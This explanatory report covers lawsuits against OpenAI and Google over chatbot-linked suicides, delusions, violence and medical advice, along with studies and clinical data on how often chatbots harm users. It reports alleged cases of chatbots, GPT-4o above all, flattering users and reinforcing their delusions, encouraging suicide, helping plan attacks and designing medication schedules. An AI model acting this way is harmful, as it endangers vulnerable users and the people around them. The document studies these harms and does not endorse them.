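About two weeks after Adam died, OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The company admitted that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The Raines quote this admission to describe the model Adam used. In a later suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes it just before alleging that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous.

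For plaintiffs, the episode is evidence that the degree of sycophancy is a design choice. If a company can increase sycophancy by accident and reduce it within a week, a less sycophantic design was feasible.

They also treat it as evidence of notice, meaning that OpenAI knew of the danger. After April 2025, the company could hardly say it was unaware that GPT-4o might encourage people's harmful ideas.

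But the dates complicate the Raines' case, because Adam never used the withdrawn update. The version that OpenAI restored was presumably close to the one he had been using, so the company fixed the problem by returning to roughly the product his parents call defective. OpenAI's statement that its April 2025 release checks included no test for sycophancy helps them more, since the earlier versions had presumably gone out without one too. The seven plaintiffs and families who sued in November 2025 are better placed, because they say the harm occurred in or after April. Anyone hurt after the withdrawal can argue that OpenAI kept selling a model whose weakness it had just described in public.

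OpenAI's later improvements might also become evidence. The Raines' complaint faulted the company for having no parental controls and for testing with isolated questions. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and by February 2026 was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. A rule usually keeps such improvements out of evidence, but the California Supreme Court held in 1974 that it does not cover strict product liability. The Raines could therefore use the improvements to prove a defect only if ChatGPT counts as a product.

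### Product or service

The court has named the litigation the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", while OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service in its filings. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes rulings that each side can use.

OpenAI can say that it transfers no product to people who use ChatGPT. The model runs on the company's computers, the company keeps changing it, and every user receives different text. In Jacobs v. Meta, a California trial court dismissed a negligent-design claim in 2023 because Facebook connects its users, which makes it "more akin to a service than a product". That reasoning fits ChatGPT badly because its users talk to OpenAI's own model, not to other people.

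The plaintiffs answer that OpenAI designs one system and sells it to a mass market. Adam paid a monthly subscription from at least January 2025. OpenAI is also the only party able to make the system safer, which is one of the usual reasons for holding manufacturers strictly liable. In 2023 a federal judge in California handling social media suits examined each disputed function separately rather than classifying whole platforms. Conway made a similar distinction in Garcia's case, and the California court could adopt it.

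The Raines' wording shows how badly traditional legal categories fit ChatGPT. They call it a product "and/or product-like software" and allege, in the standard form for these claims, that it was defective when it left OpenAI's exclusive control and reached Adam unchanged. But ChatGPT never left OpenAI's control; the company could alter it overnight, and the Raines themselves say its memory of Adam shaped the replies he received. This weakens the comparison with a defective physical product such as a ladder but strengthens the negligence claims, because a company that still controls what it sold can intervene when it sees trouble.

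If OpenAI won on this point, the Raines would lose their two strict-liability claims and have to rely mainly on negligence. The hurried testing would then matter much more, because it is evidence of how the company behaved. It also matters for punitive damages, which require the Raines to show that OpenAI consciously disregarded its users' safety.

### One judge for the California cases

One judge is likely to answer this question for dozens of families. On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern the deaths of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joe Ceccanti (48) and Joshua Enneking. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions.

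Eight days later their lawyers asked for a coordinated proceeding that would also include the Raines' suit. Coordination puts one judge in charge of the demurrers, the discovery and the disputes over experts, but the cases stay separate and each can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a killing. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for twelve cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, and recommended San Francisco as the site. He also paused all twelve until a permanent judge took over, so the parties could not argue demurrers in the meantime. The Raines probably had the most to lose from waiting, since theirs was the oldest suit and OpenAI had already answered it.

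Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding, JCCP 5431. By late July 2026 it had grown to about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Microsoft had also become a defendant. In August Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers, a liaison and a committee of six, but warned that he would restructure it if its members could not work together, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, cover five new private complaints and eight from state attorneys general, all from a single week in October.

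By early December 2026 there was no public report that Schulman had ruled on a demurrer, chosen a test case to go to trial first or set a trial date. California courts had therefore not decided the central questions of whether ChatGPT is a product, whether the First Amendment protects its output, and whether it caused any of these deaths.

To have the cases assigned to one judge, the plaintiffs' lawyers stressed how alike they are. Their petition lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all eight, including the Raines', whose complaint is mainly about suicide. The cases are alike in the design of GPT-4o and what OpenAI knew. The similarity will help the plaintiffs less with causation, because evidence about a 16-year-old with a history of suicidal thoughts has very little bearing on a 48-year-old with delusions. The lawyers expect testimony from at least 20 company witnesses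 and 15 experts before the first eight cases are ready for trial. They also note that mass litigation rarely settles until the cases are brought together, so coordination could lead these cases to settle before any jury verdict, as Garcia did.

### From suicide to delusion and medical advice

Brooks, one of the three living plaintiffs from November 2025, had no earlier mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025). He alleges that ChatGPT caused a crisis in which he lost money and his reputation. Irwin's case involves a theory of faster-than-light travel, and Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) reports that he spent a total of 63 days in psychiatric facilities.

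Suits like these avoid some of the Raines' difficulties. A living plaintiff can testify about what a warning would have changed, and doctors can examine him. OpenAI cannot argue that a suicide broke the chain of causation. If Brooks had no earlier illness, the company also loses its main defence against the Raines, though it can still argue that his illness would have appeared anyway.

A suit that Charbel Habib brought in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, also emphasizes a clean history. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Habib, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. ChatGPT allegedly led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. His father describes "a few conversations" over three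 months, far less than the hours a day that the Raines describe. This makes dependence a less likely explanation, and the police's failure to find another cause does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause.

Habib's claim is also more vulnerable to the speech defence. The Raines can point to practical information about methods, which a chatbot could withhold without taking a position on anything. Habib's lawyers attribute the harm to ideas about life and death, and philosophers have published bleak ideas on that subject for centuries. Conway kept ideas of this kind out of Garcia's product claims. Habib's better argument may be that OpenAI should not have offered open-ended conversation to a 15-year-old at all. Character.AI has already stopped offering it to minors.

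Habib's case, along with two suits over alleged psychosis that Tech Justice Law announced on the same day, includes claims of manslaughter and of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. These suits are civil, but plaintiffs in a civil case can use the breach of a criminal law to prove negligence. Four of the November 2025 suits rely in this way on a California statute against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide. The word "deliberately" makes this difficult, because the people at OpenAI who designed GPT-4o did not know the users or what the model would write to them.

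Other suits allege that ChatGPT gave bad advice. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, allege that he trusted its guidance on taking drugs. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that he once told his mother ChatGPT had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right". Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued in July 2026, alleging that medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death that October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

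These plaintiffs have less need to prove that ChatGPT made anyone emotionally dependent. They do have to address the case in which a mushroom encyclopedia's publisher was not held liable for dangerously wrong information. However, a medication schedule for one patient looks much more like treatment than a book that gives every reader the same text. The Raines similarly allege that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence.

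The argument has a drawback, because treatment is a service, and California courts do not apply strict product liability to doctors' professional services. A plaintiff who persuades Schulman that ChatGPT was acting as a doctor would also support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is not a product. The epilepsy case would then depend on negligence, and the judge would have to decide whether to measure OpenAI's care against that of a competent doctor or a competent software company.

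## Lawsuits over violence by chatbot users

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine used the chatbots that their parents blame for their deaths. When a user attacks someone else, the victim may never have dealt with the chatbot company, which gives the company extra defences. It can argue that it had no legal duty to the victim, that it could not have foreseen the attack, and that the attacker's own decision caused the injury.

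### What a company owes to strangers

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. A neighbour who overhears a threat can usually stay silent without being liable. But people whose own conduct makes an attack more likely normally have to take reasonable care. OpenAI's duty therefore depends largely on what ChatGPT did. If it strengthened a man's belief that his mother was plotting against him, OpenAI helped to create the danger. If it merely received his plans, OpenAI is more like the neighbour, and the victim's family needs an exception to the general rule.

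The best-known exception comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates a duty to the person in danger. A therapist who recognises a serious threat of violence, or by professional standards should have, must take reasonable steps to protect the victim.

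People confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and a company can later read exactly what a user wrote. The comparison is otherwise poor, because a therapist has a few dozen patients and is trained to judge how dangerous they are. No employee of OpenAI reads most of what people tell ChatGPT, so it is unclear who was supposed to recognise the threat or what professional standard a court would apply.

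Courts have also limited Tarasoff. In 1980 the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to a county that had released a young offender who threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The court reasoned that there was no identifiable victim to warn. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt the rule at all in 1991. Both decisions are unfavourable to people hurt in mass shootings, where the attacker may not have named anyone.

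A criminal's free choice traditionally breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the harm, unless the risk of that kind of act is what made the conduct careless. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. One of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court also rejected the station's First Amendment defence. The ruling helps plaintiffs, who otherwise face decades of decisions in favour of broadcasters and game makers. But the station had offered a prize for getting there first, so plaintiffs have to show that a chatbot encouraged violence in some comparable way and didn't just answer questions.

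### Delusions about other people

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, then killed himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco in December. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court later that month.

Lyons alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, that someone had put computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to kill him. She says it eventually convinced him that his mother was one of them. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes a similar allegation from the bank, that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking. The bank relies on conversations that appeared on social media,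 which may not be typical of his other conversations with ChatGPT. No court has tested either account.

The bank doesn't need Tarasoff if its allegations are true, because it alleges that ChatGPT made Soelberg dangerous to a particular person. Causation is a bigger problem, because Lyons's own complaint describes a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe", and OpenAI can use those words to argue that he would have become violent anyway. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects negligence and wrongful-death claims like these to depend heavily on causation and the facts of each case. An existing illness doesn't defeat the claim under California's substantial-factor test, but it gives a jury a reason to doubt the claim.

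Lyons may also face an obstacle that the bank does not, because she represents the killer's estate rather than that of a victim who did nothing wrong. Courts are often reluctant to compensate people for the consequences of their own serious crimes. She will presumably answer that she is suing over his suicide, and that he was too ill to be blamed for either death.

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case or pause it until the state courts had dealt with the bank's case, which had by then joined the coordinated California proceeding. The company argued that running both cases would waste the courts' resources (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026). Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. Federal judges may defer to a parallel state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, according to the Daily Journal (2026),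 and he had "substantial doubt" that the bank's case would resolve Lyons's.

Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or whether ChatGPT was defective, and no later ruling in the case appears to have been reported. But he pointed out that a model might encourage delusions in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide without causing Adams's death, and that the risk OpenAI knew about might differ between the two deaths. So the bank cannot simply rely on evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could harm its own users.

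The bank does have some evidence of its own on this point. In May 2025, three months before Adams died, OpenAI said its flattering GPT-4o update had fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions, both obvious risks to the people around them. But OpenAI had already withdrawn that update, so the bank would still have to show that the model restored in its place had some of the same fault.

Cases like Adams's may become more common. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a newer suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

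In the first such case against Google, only the user died. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Floridian going through a divorce, talked to a voice version of Gemini as his "AI wife". His father, Joel, sued in federal court in San Jose on 4 March 2026, alleging that Gemini sent Jonathan to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, where Jonathan believed the chatbot was trapped in a warehouse. Jonathan went there armed in September 2025, but the truck he expected never came. He killed himself a few days later.

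Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). Telling Gavalas that Gemini was an AI would not have corrected his delusion, because on his father's account he already knew that and believed the AI was conscious. The referrals are better evidence of care, although, as in the Raines' case, a jury would have to weigh them against everything else the chatbot wrote.

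Since no bystander was hurt, the court won't have to decide what duty Google owed strangers. The case matters to later victims mainly because Google now knows of an allegation that Gemini drew a user into planned violence, and will find it harder to argue that the next such case was unforeseeable.

### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Elizabeth Mall, an injured bystander, sued in July. The student accused of the shooting has pleaded not guilty, PBS reports, so the lawsuits rest on unproved claims about both him and OpenAI. Florida's attorney general is running a separate criminal investigation into the company.

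In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Mall alleges that over several months the accused told ChatGPT he was lonely, depressed and bullied, and discussed extremist politics, school shootings, guns and his own campus with it. She argues that these messages together amounted to "unmistakable red flags", even if no single one revealed a plan. Joshi similarly argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate.

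Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objects that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously have a murderous purpose. This is a good objection to blaming ChatGPT for any single reply, since students, novelists and worried parents also ask about school shootings. It is less convincing against Mall's argument about the whole record. But her complaint picks out messages that look ominous in hindsight, and by her own account the accused also asked for help with homework, exercise and clothes.

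Her claim about sycophancy is weaker. She quotes OpenAI's apology for the flattering update, but the company released that update about a week after the shooting. Most of the replies she objects to gave information rather than flattery, and she says ChatGPT advised the accused to seek therapy. She also alleges that he could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That will be hard to prove, because much of what she says it told him is easy to find elsewhere.

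In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn, Law360 reports. OpenAI has a strong position under Florida law if it only failed to warn, because a state appeals court has rejected the duty to warn set out in Tarasoff. Its position is weaker if ChatGPT encouraged the user, because the plaintiffs could then rely on the foreseeable-risk rule that allowed Megan Garcia's negligence claim to proceed.

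Joshi also disputed a free-speech defence, telling the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence fits a complaint about what ChatGPT wrote better than a complaint that OpenAI failed to call the police, because the failure to call concerns what the company did with information it held.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

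The suits over a shooting in Canada most resemble Tarasoff, because OpenAI's staff had looked at the user's conversations. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account and the company had banned it. OpenAI says she opened a second account, which it discovered only after the shooting.

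OpenAI has admitted that it considered alerting the police but did not, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In an April letter to the town, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", Newsday reports.

The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about how the company made that decision. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Thirty people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in San Francisco on 2 September. They claim that OpenAI's public-relations staff, under its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond (2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put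 image ahead of safety*) that public relations played no role and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. In the complaint, the plaintiffs accuse Lehane "on information and belief", meaning they think the accusation is true but do not yet have direct proof.

The plaintiffs may not need it to argue negligence. If trained reviewers recognised a credible threat, OpenAI can't object that nobody at the company knew, whoever overruled them. Unlike the psychologist in Tarasoff, OpenAI did not call the police before the shooting. The plaintiffs still have to deal with the lack of a named victim and prove that a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February. That depends on what the Canadian police would have done with the report.

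The families are also suing for aiding and abetting, which generally requires knowing about the wrong and giving real help in committing it. A wounded girl's mother filed the first claim in British Columbia in March. It alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of a planned attack, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. But a company withdraws its help when it bans an account, and OpenAI could not knowingly have helped through the second account if it did not know about it.

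OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the suits so that they can go ahead in Canada. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports the company's argument that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports dozens of these motions, which also cite the province's interest in its own gun laws and mental-health care.

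This argument is reasonable on causation but weak on duty, because OpenAI decided not to call the police and much of the evidence about that decision is presumably in San Francisco. The families also have a financial reason to prefer California, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. No ruling on the motions appears to have been reported.

British Columbia's government, whose interests OpenAI cites, would rather the case stayed in California. The province filed its own suit there on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected the staff recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Premier David Eby had already accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Attorney General Niki Sharma says OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's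 chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Outsiders cannot judge how clear the threat was without those conversations.

### The alleged stalker's account

A California judge gave one plaintiff such access within days. She is suing anonymously and alleges that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her, wrote false clinical reports that he sent to her family and colleagues, and encouraged him to threaten to kill her. Police arrested him in January 2026, but a court found him unfit to stand trial. She says a procedural failure led to his release from a mental-health facility. OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April, and she sued the next day.

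On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, and to give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes the order as a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one on limited evidence to prevent immediate harm, so this one is little indication of whether OpenAI will have to pay damages. It also placed almost no burden on the company, because the account was already suspended. A banned user can also open another account, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

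She has a stronger claim to protection than the shooting victims, because she could identify herself as the person in danger and says she reported the abuse to OpenAI. She also alleges that an automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day even though the logs named people he was targeting. If that is right, OpenAI had been warned about a named victim and could easily have acted.

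### Detecting danger means reading conversations

A company can discover that a user is dangerous only if software or staff examine what users write. According to OpenAI's description of its process, quoted in Mall's complaint, software picks out users who seem to be planning to harm others, and a small team reviews their conversations and can ban them. The team "may refer" a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI published this description in August 2025, after the Florida shooting, and said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private. The Soelberg and Gavalas cases show how hard it is to separate self-harm from threats to others, since according to their families, the same delusions made each man dangerous both to himself and to others.

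Two users are also suing OpenAI, alleging that it misled people about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI could therefore be sued both for missing a threat and for the monitoring it would need to find one.

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. In an invented example, 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99 of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand will also flag about 100,000 innocent people. Reviewers would then read the private conversations of roughly a thousand innocent users for every attacker they found.

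The judges in Tarasoff argued about the same conflict. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice William Clark, dissenting, predicted that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, so the duty would lead to more violence. Chatbot users could react similarly, and they can also switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees their conversations.

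If a company's duty depends on what it knows, it has an incentive not to review users' accounts. If OpenAI had never reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, the families would have a much weaker case. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what a careful company would have noticed, as the court did for therapists in Tarasoff, but that would push companies towards monitoring all users.

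The conflict is less severe when the complaint is about the chatbot's own replies. A company can train a model not to endorse a user's belief that his mother is spying on him, and no employee has to read the conversation. The plaintiffs in the Adams and Gavalas cases mostly ask for changes of this kind. Mall's theory would require more, because OpenAI would have to connect messages from different conversations over several months. ChatGPT's memory already does some of this to personalise its answers, so the company can hardly call it impossible. But many people who are happy for a chatbot to remember their hobbies would object if it also assessed whether to report them.

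If the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge and stalking cases are right, OpenAI's software flagged both users and people at the company then made the wrong decision, so better detection would not have been enough. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that the law should require companies to report violent threats, because the only people checking the safety systems are those who profit from them. A clear legal standard would leave executives less discretion. But if the law punished companies for missed threats and not for false alarms, they could report far too much. A false alarm can send armed police to the home of someone who is merely ill or writing a novel.

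## How often chatbots harm users, and what experiments show about cause

The lawsuits describe individual cases, so nobody can tell from them how common such harm is. In public debate, people often conflate three claims that have different levels of support. There is strong evidence that chatbots sometimes reply dangerously to people in crisis, moderate evidence that they make some users' conditions worse, and hardly any evidence on whether they raise the rate of suicide or psychosis in the population.

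### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most widely quoted figures. The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people fall into more than one group. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If those percentages haven't changed, about 1.8 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

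OpenAI does not appear to have updated these estimates since October 2025. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), the company published its first report on teenagers' use a year later.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag conversations that seemed to fit. As with would-be attackers, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania and the system wrongly flagged another 0.05%, OpenAI would still report 0.07%. The company admits it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. The system presumably also misses people who hide what they are thinking.

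Even a perfect count would not measure harm. Someone may bring ChatGPT suicidal thoughts that began years earlier, and the conversation may make them worse, ease them or change nothing. Nearly everyone who calls a crisis line is in distress, but that doesn't show that crisis lines cause distress. The count can also miss people a chatbot harms, such as a user who follows bad medical advice without ever sounding upset.

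### Deaths that would happen anyway

The World Health Organization's latest global suicide rate is 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). (IASP is the International Association for Suicide Prevention.) The rate is for 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots cannot have affected it much. If 1.2 billion people died by suicide at that rate, the yearly total would be

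$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{8.9}{100{,}000} = 106{,}800$$

or about 2,050 a week. That is how many deaths to expect among ChatGPT's users if it had no effect on any of them. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* adds that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies, which would mean roughly two million attempts a year.

The estimate is rough because suicide rates differ so much between regions. Global Issues' *'Shift the narrative' on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives 4.0 per 100,000 for the Eastern Mediterranean and 11.5 for Africa. At those rates, 48,000 and 138,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year. ChatGPT's users are distributed differently from the world's population and include few small children, but no reasonable correction would bring the number near zero. Tens of thousands of users would die by suicide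 every year even if ChatGPT had no effect, some of them soon after talking to it, so a list of such deaths can't show by itself that ChatGPT raises the risk.

A real effect could also go unnoticed in a total this large. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 1,070 more or fewer people would die each year, a change that would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

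The calculation has little bearing on any one lawsuit. Adam Raine's parents base their case on what ChatGPT wrote to him, not on the mere fact that he used it. OpenAI can't argue that Adam would have died anyway just because many other users would have.

Statistics could matter more once experts testify. In cases over drugs and chemicals, some American courts look for a study in which exposure more than doubled the risk, because then more than half of the exposed people who fell ill would not have fallen ill without the exposure. Chatbots have almost certainly not doubled the suicide rate among all users, because that would add 107,000 deaths a year to a world total that was 727,000 in 2021. But the risk could double among a smaller group, such as people with a psychotic illness, while barely changing the average across all users.

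### Replies to people in crisis

Researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot that might harm them, so they simulate such users or replay old conversations. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published one of the largest simulations in August 2026. In it, 157 simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Automated judges checked the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with clinicians.

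The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found almost no cases of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide. These models did worse when a user presented the danger as a practical task. Many would help with a story about suicide even when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. "Models aren't great at detecting that," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026).

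In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, mostly while using GPT-4o. They selected 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages in which the chatbot had behaved in ways linked to delusions. They showed other models each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had them write the next reply, and used another model as judge. The original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false belief, 86% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for one version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

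These figures exaggerate the progress. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same messages, its rate fell from 86% to 50%. The fairer comparison is 50% to GPT-5.4's 16%, which is still a large improvement.

Long conversations remain a problem. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. This supports the Raines' complaint that OpenAI should not have relied on single questions to test its models. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an audit of 810 simulated conversations in which the risk grew within ten turns, fastest for users with mania or psychosis.

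OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. This need not contradict the findings of Moore and colleagues, because OpenAI's published comparison covered users who asked for self-harm instructions. A model can refuse every such request and still do nothing to discourage the user, which Moore and colleagues counted as a failure.

The researchers' judging method agreed with human labels only 78% of the time. They also never fed a model's new reply back into the conversation, so they could not tell whether a better early answer would have stopped the user's beliefs from escalating.

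Safeguards around the model can fail too. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found in October 2026 that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five areas. Chakarian describes a report that the chatbot's suicide safeguards had failed to alert parents.

It is therefore well established that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously, though the best recent models do so much less often. Nobody outside the companies knows how often it happens in ordinary use, because testers deliberately pick hard cases. Testers have also concentrated on emergencies, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that this has left a gap in research on more everyday conversations.

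### What doctors have recorded

The best evidence that some chatbot users got worse, and didn't just receive dangerous replies, comes from medical records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read those notes by hand. They judged that a chatbot had worsened the psychosis of 28 patients, or 0.013% of the people whose records they searched.

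In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have strengthened existing symptoms. In six, the AI became the subject of the delusion. Bergson and colleagues classified only three patients as previously healthy people with new symptoms set off by a chatbot. Plaintiffs such as Allan Brooks say they had no earlier mental illness, and doctors have rarely recorded chatbots setting off new symptoms in such people.

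Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients who had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes. People may be especially open to a chatbot's encouragement when psychosis is beginning and they are not yet sure what to believe. Alternatively, doctors may ask more questions about a patient's recent life when the illness is new.

The 0.013% figure is probably too low, since doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania for any reason, whereas the Vanderbilt figure covers patients whose notes linked a worsening to a chatbot.

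The months after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 made up about 57% of the study period, but doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases (86%) during that time. GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic, which may help explain the difference. But many more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to read about the problem in the news.

Danish psychiatrists did a similar search of about 54,000 patients' records and found 38 people whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 with delusions. They also found 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for companionship or to understand their illness. One of the psychiatrists, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that doctors now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes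 that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Both positions are reasonable, because a doctor can advise caution on weaker evidence than a scientist needs to claim a cause.

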